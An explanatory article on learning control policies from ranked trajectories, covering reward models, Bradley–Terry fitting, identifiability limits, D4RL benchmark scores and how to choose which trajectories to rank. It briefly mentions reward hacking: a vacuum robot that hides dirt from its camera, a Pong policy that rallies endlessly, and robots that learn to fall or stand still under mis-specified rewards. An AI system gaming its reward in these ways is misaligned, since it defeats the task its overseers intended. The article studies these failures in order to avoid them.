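# Learning control policies from ranked trajectories, and what happens when the rankings are wrong

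## Logs without rewards, and the idea of ranking them

Learning from ranked trajectories trains a controller, such as the program that moves a robot or a video game character, from recordings of past behaviour. A person ranks some of the recordings from worst to best. A computer fits a scoring function to that ranking, uses it to score every recorded moment, and trains the controller to behave in ways that score well. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a controller to collect as much reward as possible. It is meant for cases where recordings are plentiful but nobody has written down what counts as reward.

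### The basic terms

In one example, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward as fast as it can without falling over. Its *state* at each instant consists of the height and tilt of its body, the angles of its joints, and the speeds at which all of these are changing. The controller picks an *action*, here a torque for each joint. The simulator then computes the next state, and the cycle repeats many times a second. A *policy* is the controller's rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run, and a single step (state, action, next state) is a *transition*.

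A *reward* is a number attached to each step. For the hopping robot it might be forward speed, plus a small bonus for staying upright, minus a penalty for large torques. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms weight early rewards more heavily than late ones and look for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. It matters that the sum runs over the whole trajectory. A violent lunge earns a good reward for an instant and may put the robot on the ground half a second later.

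In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from the rewards it collects as it acts. *Offline* reinforcement learning instead trains the policy on a fixed *log* of trajectories, which suits machines that are expensive or dangerous to experiment with. Its usual form, however, needs a reward for every transition in the log.

### Why logs lack rewards, and why copying them falls short

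Sensors record joint angles and the controller records torques, so states and actions are logged almost automatically. A reward, however, requires someone to decide what is good. For example, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) point out in *TROFI* that a video game studio can gather enormous amounts of play from test sessions and from players after release, but it wants computer-controlled characters whose behaviour is human-like and enjoyable, which is hard to express as a formula. There is also too much data to label by hand.

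Even for simpler goals, a reward formula is hard to get right. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four reasons. A policy may collect the reward without doing the task, like a vacuum robot that covers up dirt so that its camera can't detect it. The reward has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these two purposes conflict. Some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a treatment-planning problem, would call for an infinite penalty, which the standard algorithms cannot handle. And where there are several aims, someone has to decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how much extra speed would make up for one fall.

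A log may also have been recorded before the task was chosen. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) started with recordings of a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze, and wanted a policy that circles the maze counter-clockwise. Rewards for reaching the original destinations would have been no use for training that policy.

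The obvious way to learn a policy without rewards is *behaviour cloning*, which trains the policy to copy the logged actions. For continuous actions such as torques, it typically minimises the squared difference between the policy's action and the logged one, averaged over the log. This objective doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. If, in some tilted posture, the skilled runs push off hard and the clumsy runs barely push at all, the cloned policy learns a push somewhere in between, which may be worse than either. The policy can slightly outperform the log when the logged mistakes are random and average out, but the training doesn't optimise for this. Copying only the best tenth of the log would require the missing returns to identify which runs belong in it.

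Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) measured the problem on eight Atari games in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, using twelve recordings of mixed quality for each game. A form of cloning that uses only the screen images scored below the recordings' average in all eight games. In Breakout it scored 13 points, while the recordings averaged 14.5 and the best reached 32.

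A policy trained on rewards can go beyond the recorded runs by recombining parts of different trajectories. If one run goes from A to B and another from B to C, the policy can learn to go from A to C, although no recorded run did. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this stitching in *D4RL*. It depends on knowing which parts are worth joining, so when the log has no rewards, some judgement about quality has to come from outside it.

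### Four things a person can supply

A *demonstration* is a run of the task that the person performs, for instance by steering the robot. A *numerical reward* is a number for each step, usually computed by a formula. A *rating* is a grade for a whole trajectory, say 7 out of 10. A *ranking* orders whole trajectories without showing how much better one is than another.

Demonstrations require the most from the person, who has to be able to do the task, and few people can control the joints of a one-legged robot. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gives swarm robotics as a field where the expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the target behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do. Rating takes no such skill, but the rater has to keep a steady scale, so that a 7 in the morning is still a 7 in the afternoon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*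 (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) notes in passing that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on simulated robots, but doesn't measure the size of the effect. The paper also tests both kinds of label with the true reward in place of a human judge. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips worked much better than one fitted to the clips' exact total rewards, probably because those totals varied so widely in scale. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

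These inputs can be converted in only one direction. Sorting by rating gives a ranking, but the ratings can't be recovered from the ranking, as Wirth and colleagues note. Demonstrations also imply comparisons if one assumes that the demonstrated run beats every alternative, but that assumption is plainly false for a log of players with mixed skill.

A ranking in turn breaks down into ordered pairs. In a list of n trajectories from worst to best, the one in place k stands above k − 1 others, so the number of pairs is

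0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2.

Ten trajectories give 45 pairs and twelve give 66, but a person can rank them without judging every pair. Someone who uses binary search to insert each new trajectory into the sorted list can order ten of them with at most 25 comparisons. The remaining pairs follow from the order if the judgements are consistent, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The drawback is that one misplaced trajectory can reverse several pairs at once.

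### The procedure

The method has four steps. First, someone ranks a few trajectories from the log. Second, a computer fits a *reward model*, usually a neural network that assigns a number to each state, so that the numbers have a larger sum along a higher-ranked trajectory than along a lower-ranked one. Third, the reward model *relabels* the log by attaching a predicted reward to every transition, including those in the many unranked trajectories. Fourth, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled log, treating the predicted rewards as if they had been recorded with the data. For the hopping robot, a person might put a run in which the robot topples at once at the bottom and a long, fast run at the top. If the fitting goes well, the reward model gives high numbers to upright, fast-moving states wherever they occur, including in the good opening seconds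 of a run that later ended in a fall.

### D4RL and the normalised score

Most tests of this procedure use D4RL, a collection of logs and matching simulators that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Three of its simulated robots appear throughout the literature: *hopper* (the one-legged robot above), *halfcheetah* (a flat two-legged runner), and *walker2d* (a two-legged walker). Each robot comes with several logs, produced by policies of different skill levels.

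- *Medium*: Fu and colleagues trained a policy by trial and error, stopped the training early, and recorded a million transitions from the half-trained result.
- *Medium-replay*: everything the learner had experienced on its way to the medium level, from the first stumbles on. These logs are much smaller, with about 201,000 transitions for hopper and 101,000 for each of the other two.
- *Medium-expert*: two million transitions, half from an expert policy and half from a weaker one.
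- *Expert*: runs of the expert policy only.

D4RL logs contain rewards, which makes them useful for testing this idea. A researcher can rank trajectories by their true returns instead of using a human judge, hide the rewards, run the procedure, and then measure the finished policy with the true reward. Sestini and colleagues did this and left human rankings for later research, so their scores show what an accurate ranking can achieve.

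Raw returns differ greatly in size from robot to robot, so D4RL converts them:

normalised score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and the reference expert about 100, though a policy can score outside that range. On hopper, the expert's return is 3,234 and the random policy's is about −20. In the 2020 tests, behaviour cloning on hopper's medium log earned a return of 923.5, which converts to a score of 29.0. One point equals about 33 units of return on hopper and about 124 on halfcheetah.

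The table gives normalised scores that Sestini and colleagues report for two ways of training on the same logs. The score before the slash is for behaviour cloning, and the score after it is for the *true-reward baseline*, which is offline reinforcement learning with the benchmark's own rewards.

| Log | hopper | halfcheetah | walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 30.0 / 59.3 | 36.6 / 48.2 | 11.4 / 83.8 |
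| medium-replay | 19.7 / 64.2 | 34.7 / 44.2 | 8.3 / 78.1 |
| medium-expert | 89.6 / 98.4 | 67.6 / 88.9 | 12.0 / 110.2 |
| expert | 111.5 / 110.2 | 105.2 / 96.2 | 56.0 / 110.3 |

The true-reward baseline scores higher than cloning on ten of the twelve logs. The two exceptions are expert logs, where copying works well. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size, because cloning scores for logs of the same name vary a good deal between publications. On halfcheetah medium-expert, Fu and colleagues report 35.8 and Sestini and colleagues report 67.6. On hopper medium-expert, the figures are 111.9 and 89.6. A high score also doesn't prove that the rewards were responsible for it. Shin and colleagues found that on many D4RL logs, replacing every reward with zero or a constant trained a policy about as good as the true rewards did.

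Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL remains the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, although its logs depend on simulator software that nobody maintains any longer. Their library offers new logs for the same three robots. Its reference experts score 1.34 times as high as D4RL's on halfcheetah and 1.49 times as high on walker2d, so a policy that scores 100 on D4RL's scale would score only about 75 and 67 on theirs. Scores on the two scales are therefore not directly comparable.

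### How the method came about

Researchers were learning policies from ranked behaviour before they applied the idea to fixed logs. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a policy and an expert rank it against earlier ones. The computer used the ranking to estimate how good any policy is, and the robot used that estimate to propose the next one. The expert only had to recognise which behaviour came closer to the goal. At the same conference, Cheng and colleagues (2011) added preference learning to an existing reinforcement learning method in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. By 2017, when Wirth and colleagues surveyed the field, there were many such algorithms, and the expert typically answered questions while the policy learned. That same year, Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to neural networks. People compared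 pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and about 700 answers were enough to nearly match training on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks. Results were poor when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In the game Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

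Work on fixed rankings has gone against that advice, with some success. T-REX, published by Brown and colleagues in 2019, took all its human input at the start, as a ranked set of mediocre demonstrations. Its policies beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games, but training them still required a simulator. Shin and colleagues removed that need in 2023 with OPRL, which picks clips from an existing log for a person to compare and then trains the policy on the same log. TROFI, from 2025, combined T-REX's way of fitting a reward model with an offline algorithm, and came close to the true-reward baseline on most of the logs in the table. Offline training may be part of why a ranking made once can be enough. The Pong policy moved into situations that its early comparisons had not covered as it learned, whereas an offline algorithm is designed to keep the policy close to behaviour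 in the log, which is also the source of the ranked trajectories.

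## Why a ranking can replace a reward signal, and what it leaves undetermined

A ranking can replace rewards because a learner uses rewards only to tell better policies from worse ones, and many different reward functions put policies in the same order. The learner needs to recover only one of those functions from the ranking. Sometimes the ranking contains too little information for that, even when every judgement in it is correct.

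### What a policy optimiser needs

Tripling every reward triples the return of every trajectory and the expected return J(π) of every policy, so the policies keep their order. Multiplying by any positive factor preserves this order, so the units of the rewards don't affect which policy is best. A negative factor would reverse the order.

Another harmless change is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Along a trajectory, the discounted amount added on entering a state equals the discounted amount subtracted on leaving it one step later, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. (Φ must be zero wherever an episode ends, or a term for the final state would remain too.) The returns of all trajectories from the same start therefore shift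 by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that only potential shaping has this effect.

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. An optimiser that always found the best policy could tolerate further differences, since only the top of the order would matter. Real algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order.

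The goal, then, is a reward function that orders policies correctly. A ranking orders trajectories, and only a few of them.

### Each ranked pair is an inequality

Ranking trajectory B above trajectory A means that the rewards along B sum to more than the rewards along A. A single ranked pair therefore rules out the reward function that is zero everywhere, because it would give both trajectories the same sum. Brown and colleagues point this out as an advantage of T-REX over standard inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrations appear close to optimal. The all-zero reward meets that condition for any demonstrations.

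A small example shows how much a few pairs can settle. Suppose that only distance and falls matter, so that the return of a run is

return = w₁ × distance + w₂ × falls,

and that a person ranks three runs, B over A over C. The table gives their returns under three choices of the weights (w₁, w₂), along with a run D that the person hasn't ranked.

| Run | Distance | Falls | Return with (1, −1.2) | Return with (1, −10) | Return with (−0.1, −1) |
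|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | −7 | −1.3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1.4 | −19 | −2.1 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 2.6 | −15 | −2.5 |

All three choices of weights reproduce the ranking of B, A and C, but they place D differently. With (1, −1.2), D ranks first of the four because its extra distance outweighs two falls. With (1, −10), it ranks third. With (−0.1, −1), it ranks last because moving forward is penalised. A robot trained with these last weights would learn to stand still, even though they reproduce every judgement the person made.

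Ranking B over A requires 2w₁ > 3w₁ + w₂, or w₂ < −w₁. Ranking A over C requires 3w₁ + w₂ > w₁ + 2w₂, or w₂ < 2w₁. Ranking B over C follows from these two and adds no further constraint. Neither inequality forces w₁ to be positive.

Asking the person to place D narrows the set considerably. C and D both have two falls, so comparing them isolates the effect of distance, and any place above C makes w₁ positive. If a unit of distance is then worth 1, D's place also limits the cost of a fall:

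- D at the top: a fall costs between 1 and 1.5.
- D between B and A: a fall costs between 1.5 and 2.
- D between A and C: a fall costs more than 2.

Since scaling doesn't matter, only the direction of the pair (w₁, w₂) does, and the possible directions form a circle. About 20% of the circle is consistent with the original ranking, but only about 3% is if D is moved to the top.

With more features, each pair still cuts the space of weights in two and keeps one side. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, calculate that each random cut removes about half of the remaining wrong reward functions. Seven cuts would then remove 99% of them. They add that nobody can draw such random cuts in practice. Real trajectories come from a few policies and resemble one another, so many pairs cut in nearly the same place. The features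 of a neural network's reward function are also much harder to list than distance and falls.

### The Bradley–Terry model: when choices reveal magnitude

Someone who compares two similar runs several times may not always choose the same one. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that the chance of choosing one trajectory over another depends on the difference between their returns R:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_B − R_A))).

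Under the Bradley-Terry model, two trajectories with equal returns each have a 50% chance of being ranked higher. If the returns differ, the trajectory with the higher return is ranked higher with a probability of 73% for a difference of 1, 88% for a difference of 2, and more than 99% for a difference of 5. T-REX fits its reward model by making the given ranking as probable as possible under this formula.

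If the model is right, inconsistent choices reveal how far apart two returns are, because the formula also works backwards:

R_B − R_A = ln( P / (1 − P) ).

Suppose that, over many repetitions, the person chooses B over A 55% of the time and A over C 96% of the time. The differences are then about 0.2 and 3.2. In terms of the weights, −w₁ − w₂ = 0.2 and 2w₁ − w₂ = 3.2, which gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1.2. Many reward functions fitted the ranking, but only one fits these two frequencies. If the person's general level of inconsistency is unknown, the frequencies still determine the ratio of the weights, though not their overall scale, and the best policy depends only on the ratio.

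A ranked list contains no such frequencies, since each pair appears once and in one order. The Bradley–Terry formula can still be fitted to it, but the size of the fitted differences has little to do with the person. Under the weights (1, −1.2), the three pairs in the example have a joint probability of 0.51. Multiplying both weights by ten raises it to 0.88 without changing the order of policies. The weights (1, −10) reach 0.9999. Maximising the probability therefore keeps widening the gaps until training ends or something limits the size of the rewards.

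Even real inconsistency can have more than one explanation. A person may choose B over A only 55% of the time because B is barely better, or because they are paying little attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate these explanations. For any candidate reward function, some combination of inattention and default leanings towards one option reproduces the frequencies exactly, so collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help.

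The model also assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue against this with two short clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and one of a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The rewards within the clips favour the car that is about to crash, but most people would probably prefer the escape. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions, and they found that regret predicted human subjects' choices better than the rewards within the clips did. If the environment involves no chance, the two accounts agree on complete trajectories that share a start and continue to a natural end. The problem therefore affects rankings of complete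 trajectories less than comparisons of clips.

### When the order of trajectories is not enough

Missing magnitudes matter most when the same action can turn out well or badly. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning some positive amount or losing 10. A perfectly consistent person ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, however large the win is. If the win is worth 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average and is better. If it is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. The ranking is the same in both cases, so more comparisons between these outcomes cannot show which action to take.

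Skalse and colleagues work out in general how much can be learned about a reward function from comparisons. They assume unlimited data, so no learning algorithm could resolve the remaining ambiguity from the same kind of data. In the table, "noisy" choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known level of inconsistency.

| What the person compares | What remains undetermined about the reward |
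|---|---|
| All possible stretches of behaviour, noisy choices | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories, noisy choices | Potential shaping that shifts all starting states equally, and rewards that no run can reach |
| All possible stretches of behaviour, consistent choices | At least positive scaling and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero |
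| Whole trajectories, consistent choices | At least the same shaping, positive scaling and unreachable rewards, and possibly more |
| Gambles between whole trajectories, consistent choices | Exactly the same shaping, positive scaling and unreachable rewards |

Noisy choices are therefore more informative than consistent ones, because how often a person picks each side can indicate how much better one is than the other, as in the 55% example. This advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair often enough to measure those frequencies. Other kinds of mistake may not reveal how large the difference is.

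An ordinary ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. As the row on gambles shows, a person can supply this information by saying whether they prefer the safe outcome or an even chance of the win and the loss. Whatever remains undetermined after that doesn't affect the order of policies. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of the data sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but that consistent comparisons of trajectories are an exception when outcomes involve chance.

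How much the missing magnitudes matter depends on the task. The physics of the D4RL robots is deterministic apart from small variations in the starting pose, so an action's outcome is rarely uncertain. The magnitudes would matter much more in treatment planning, where the same dose may cure one patient and harm another.

*ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that Bradley–Terry values can be compared only between items linked by a chain of comparisons. A single ranked list links all its items. If two people rank different sets of trajectories, only the features that the sets share relate one list to the other.

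### The additive constant

Fitting procedures often compare snippets of equal length instead of whole runs. For the simulated robots, T-REX uses snippets of 50 steps. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step then adds 50c to the total reward of both snippets. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the totals, which stays the same, so equal-length comparisons cannot determine c, however many are collected.

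Adding a constant to every reward doesn't matter when all episodes have the same length, because all returns shift by the same amount. Halfcheetah episodes always run for 1,000 steps. In hopper and walker2d, however, a fall ends the episode, so the constant can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the hopping robot earns 2 per step. Without discounting, a full run of 1,000 steps earns 2,000, and a run that ends in a fall after 100 steps earns 200. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these returns to −1,000 and −100, so the robot now does best by falling over as soon as possible. With a large positive constant, staying upright for longer earns more than moving well, so a robot that stands still can earn a higher return than one that runs and sometimes falls.

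This is also why potential shaping requires Φ to be zero where an episode ends. If Φ equals k in every state, shaping adds the constant γk − k to each step. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but in a task that does, a constant Φ violates the requirement unless k is zero.

Ranking whole runs of different lengths gives some information about the constant. If the person ranks the full run above the one that ends in a fall, and the fitting uses their complete returns, then 1,000 × (2 + c) must exceed 100 × (2 + c), so c must be greater than −2. Cutting the runs into snippets of equal length discards this information.

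Knox and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. They treat the time after an episode ends as a state that always earns 0, and include comparisons in which the episode ends partway through one clip and the rest of that clip is spent in this state. This gives the reward function a fixed zero point. Without such clips, learning under the standard assumption performed very badly in their grid worlds, with both simulated and human judgements. The remedy assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode ends, which may be false if, for example, finishing early frees the robot for another useful task.

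It does not remove the problem completely either. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) simulated people who judge by regret, fitted the usual model to their choices, and found that the learned numbers could still push a policy towards or away from ending the episode. If the policy can collect a positive total each time it goes round a loop, it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, it finishes even when it should continue. The extra clips brought the learned numbers closer to the correct zero point, but not all the way. Many implementations avoid the question by forcing all episodes to the same length or shifting the rewards to an average of zero. These choices also fix the constant, but for reasons unrelated to what the person wanted.

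### When the trained policy beats the recorded runs

The reward function doesn't have to be exactly right for the method to be useful. Brown and colleagues give a condition under which a policy is certain to outperform the average of the demonstrations. Their paper introduces D-REX, a variant of T-REX that creates its own ranking by adding increasing amounts of random action to a cloned policy, but the condition applies however the reward function was learned. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. The policy is guaranteed to do better if

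G > F + 2E / (1 − γ).

Here G is how far the demonstrations' average return falls below the best possible expected return. E is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. F, which measures how differently the trained policy and the best policy behave, is the largest difference between them in the expected discounted total of any one feature.

The proof bounds how far the trained policy can fall below the best one. Differences in the two policies' behaviour account for at most F, because the weights add up to at most 1. Errors in the reward can overstate one policy's reward by up to E at each step and understate the other's by up to E, which adds at most 2E/(1 − γ) over all discounted steps. If F + 2E/(1 − γ) is smaller than G, the trained policy outperforms the demonstrations.

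With γ = 0.99 and true rewards between 0 and 1, the best possible return is at most 100. A worst-case reward error of 0.01 then contributes 2 to the right-hand side, and an error of 0.1 contributes 20. Poor demonstrations therefore allow a much larger reward error than good ones, which fits T-REX's success with mediocre demonstrations.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be far too strict. A constant error of 0.1 in every state would count as 20, even though it doesn't change the order of policies in a task without early endings. The condition is also hard to apply because computing G, F or E requires knowing the true reward. E covers every state, including those that no ranked trajectory visits, and F is small only if the trained policy already behaves much like the best policy. The theorem therefore explains how improvement is possible, but we can't use it to predict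 whether a particular ranking will produce improvement. It also concerns improvement over the average demonstration, whereas T-REX's policies often beat the best demonstration.

### Correct judgements, wrong policy

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) present R4, a method that learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" by comparing the order of the predicted returns with the order of the ratings. They assume that the ratings contain no errors and that the reward model can represent the person's true reward function. Under these assumptions, they prove that the functions that minimise R4's training objective are exactly those that give every higher-rated trajectory a larger return than every lower-rated one. The true reward function is therefore always among them. An earlier rating-based method lacks this guarantee because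 it pulls all trajectories with the same rating towards the same return, which can exclude the true function.

A ranking without ties is the special case in which every trajectory has its own rating. For the runs B, A and C, the theorem allows the weights (1, −1.2), (1, −10) and (−0.1, −1), the last of which penalises moving forward. No other objective could exclude those weights without a further assumption or another judgement. The theorem does not determine which of the fitting functions the training will find.

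The Bradley–Terry likelihood does favour some functions over others, and its choice can be bad. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct a case with a single state and three actions. The true reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for actions 2 and 3. There are four demonstrators:

- a good one, who always takes action 1;
- two middling ones, who almost always take action 2 and occasionally action 1;
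- a bad one, who always takes action 3.

All three comparisons in the data are correct: the good demonstrator and both middling demonstrators each beat the bad one. Kim and colleagues require the learned rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, so more reward for one action leaves less for the others. Rewarding action 1 mostly helps to explain one comparison, while rewarding action 2 helps to explain two, so the likelihood is highest when action 2 gets all the reward. If the middling demonstrators take action 1 in 1% of cases, the data have a probability of about 0.27 under this wrong reward and about 0.18 under the true one. A policy trained on the wrong reward always takes action 2 and earns 0, while the best policy earns 1. Repeating the same comparisons would not change this.

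The example proves that correct comparisons and a perfectly optimised likelihood do not guarantee a good policy. However, it depends on nobody having compared the good demonstrator with the middling ones. A full ranking would include those two comparisons, and adding them to the same calculation moves the maximum to the true reward. The example also depends on the limit on total reward. Without it, a reward model could raise the values of actions 1 and 2 together and fit all three comparisons as closely as desired, which would leave the order of the two actions undetermined rather than wrong. R4's objective would rule out the reward that the likelihood selects, because that reward gives the good and bad demonstrators equal returns. But it would allow rewards of 0.01, 0.99 and 0, which satisfy all three comparisons and still make action 2 look best.

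Kim and colleagues use this case to argue for their own method, which avoids the error. Their method also receives extra information, an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. In this example the limit for the good demonstrator is zero, so the learner is in effect told that action 1 is optimal. Someone who only ranks trajectories doesn't supply that fact, so the learner has to infer it by comparing the good and middling behaviour.

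## Choosing which trajectories to rank, and how many

Whoever collects a ranking has to choose how many trajectories to rank, which ones to include, and what kind of question to ask about them. These choices determine which comparisons the ranking contains, and a missing comparison can lead to a bad policy, as in the three-action example.

### How many trajectories to rank

In their tests of TROFI, Sestini and colleagues used true return to rank either all the trajectories in each of twelve D4RL logs or a random 50%, 10% or 5% of them. They always trained the policy on the whole log. The table gives the sum of the twelve normalised scores and the results for three of the logs, with standard deviations over five runs.

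| Share ranked | Sum of twelve scores | halfcheetah medium | hopper medium | walker2d medium-replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 959.9 | 43.2 ± 0.0 | 80.3 ± 1.2 | 52.7 ± 26.4 |
| 50% | 987.3 | 48.2 ± 0.2 | 69.4 ± 1.5 | 44.4 ± 22.1 |
| 10% | 971.2 | 53.8 ± 0.4 | 72.0 ± 1.3 | 50.5 ± 17.0 |
| 5% | 963.4 | 55.1 ± 0.3 | 74.0 ± 1.3 | 40.2 ± 20.7 |

The sums differ by less than 3%, so ranking a twentieth of the trajectories worked about as well overall as ranking all of them. Scores on individual logs changed much more. On halfcheetah medium, the score rose steadily as fewer trajectories were ranked. On walker2d medium-replay, the score fell from 52.7 to 40.2, but the runs differed so much that the drop may be due to chance.

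Sestini and colleagues do not explain the gains from smaller rankings. Near-ties are an unlikely cause, because a random subset contains about the same proportion of close pairs as the full log. If all five runs used the same random subset, some of the differences may come from which trajectories happened to be in it.

For their main results, Sestini and colleagues used the share that had worked best on each log in preliminary experiments. Those scores total 1,017.5, about 30 points more than any single share achieved across all the logs. Choosing the share this way requires a true reward to check against, so the sums in the table better indicate what someone without one can expect.

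They also say that 5% of the hopper dataset is only 10 trajectories, which doesn't match published counts. According to *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023), hopper's medium log has 2,186 trajectories and its expert log has 1,027, so 5% is about 109 and 51. For hopper medium-replay, the same paper reports 2,041 trajectories and *Skill Decision Transformer* (2023) reports 1,801, so 5% is about 102 or 90. Hopper logs contain many trajectories because falls cut episodes short. Trajectories in the medium log average about 457 steps, compared with 1,000 for halfcheetah.

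Of the twelve logs, only halfcheetah medium-replay, with 202 trajectories, is small enough for 5% to be about ten. The policy scored 37.0 with 5% of that log ranked, 45.3 with half ranked and 39.1 with all of it ranked. Halfcheetah's medium log has 1,000 trajectories, so 5% of it is 50. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) confirms the count of 1,000. TROFI's results therefore support ranking roughly 50 to 160 trajectories on most logs, but provide little evidence about ranking only ten. T-REX's success with twelve recordings per Atari game is better evidence that a dozen can be enough, although T-REX trained its policies in the game itself.

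### Which trajectories to rank

A random sample is adequate if it is large enough to include both good and bad behaviour. In hopper medium-replay, the average return is 467 and the best is 3,193, or about 15 and 99 on the normalised scale, so good runs are rare. If 5% of a log's trajectories are good, a random sample of ten misses all of them 60% of the time, while a sample of 100 misses them all 0.6% of the time. Random sampling is therefore much safer with the sample sizes Sestini and colleagues mostly used than when someone can rank only ten trajectories.

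A smaller sample can be chosen to cover different levels of quality. In simulated tests with a fixed set of ratings, Kharyal and colleagues grouped trajectories by true return and drew equally many from each group. When true returns are unknown, one needs a rough substitute, such as how long the robot stayed upright, how experienced the player was, or the return predicted by a first reward model. Kharyal and colleagues used predicted returns when their policy was still learning by trial and error, taking some snippets from trajectories with high predicted returns and the rest from lower ones. They also asked for more ratings early in training. Dropping both practices made little difference in two of three tasks.

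*Active* selection uses the answers so far to choose the next question. In OPRL, Shin and colleagues start by asking a person to compare random pairs of snippets. They fit several reward models to the answers, each from a different random initialisation. If a fraction p of the models predicts that the person will prefer the first snippet in a new pair, the models' disagreement is p(1 − p). This ranges from 0 when they all agree to 0.25 when they split evenly. Shin and colleagues then ask the person to judge the pair with the most disagreement, update the models, and repeat.

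Shin and colleagues also tried choosing pairs by *information gain*, which is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average of their individual uncertainties. If two models both predict a 50% chance that the first snippet is preferred, the gain is zero because their predictions match. If one predicts 99% and the other 1%, the gain is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.

They compared these methods on five tasks where training on uninformative rewards works badly, and used the true return to answer every ranking query. In this table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

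| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Halfcheetah, random behaviour | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

The active methods needed few labels. The small maze took 5 random pairs and 5 active questions, the medium maze 5 and 10, and halfcheetah 50 and 150. Choosing pairs by disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five tasks. Shin and colleagues say in their discussion that it won on all five, but random pairs did better on merging traffic. The results average only three runs and depend on a good estimate of uncertainty. When Shin and colleagues estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network, choosing by disagreement did worse than random pairs on four of the five tasks.

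A question can reduce uncertainty about the reward without helping to find a good policy. For instance, reward models may disagree about two kinds of fall that any sensible policy would avoid. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, therefore choose questions by their effect on long-term value. They train a *value function*, which estimates future return, for each of several reward models. With two value functions V₁ and V₂, they choose the trajectories A and B that maximise

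| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |.

If V₁ gives A and B the values 10 and 4 while V₂ gives them 5 and 9, the result is 10, and the person's answer will support one value function over the other. If V₂ gives them 6 and 0 instead, the result is 0. The two functions then assign different values to each trajectory, but both rate A 6 higher than B, so the question isn't worth asking.

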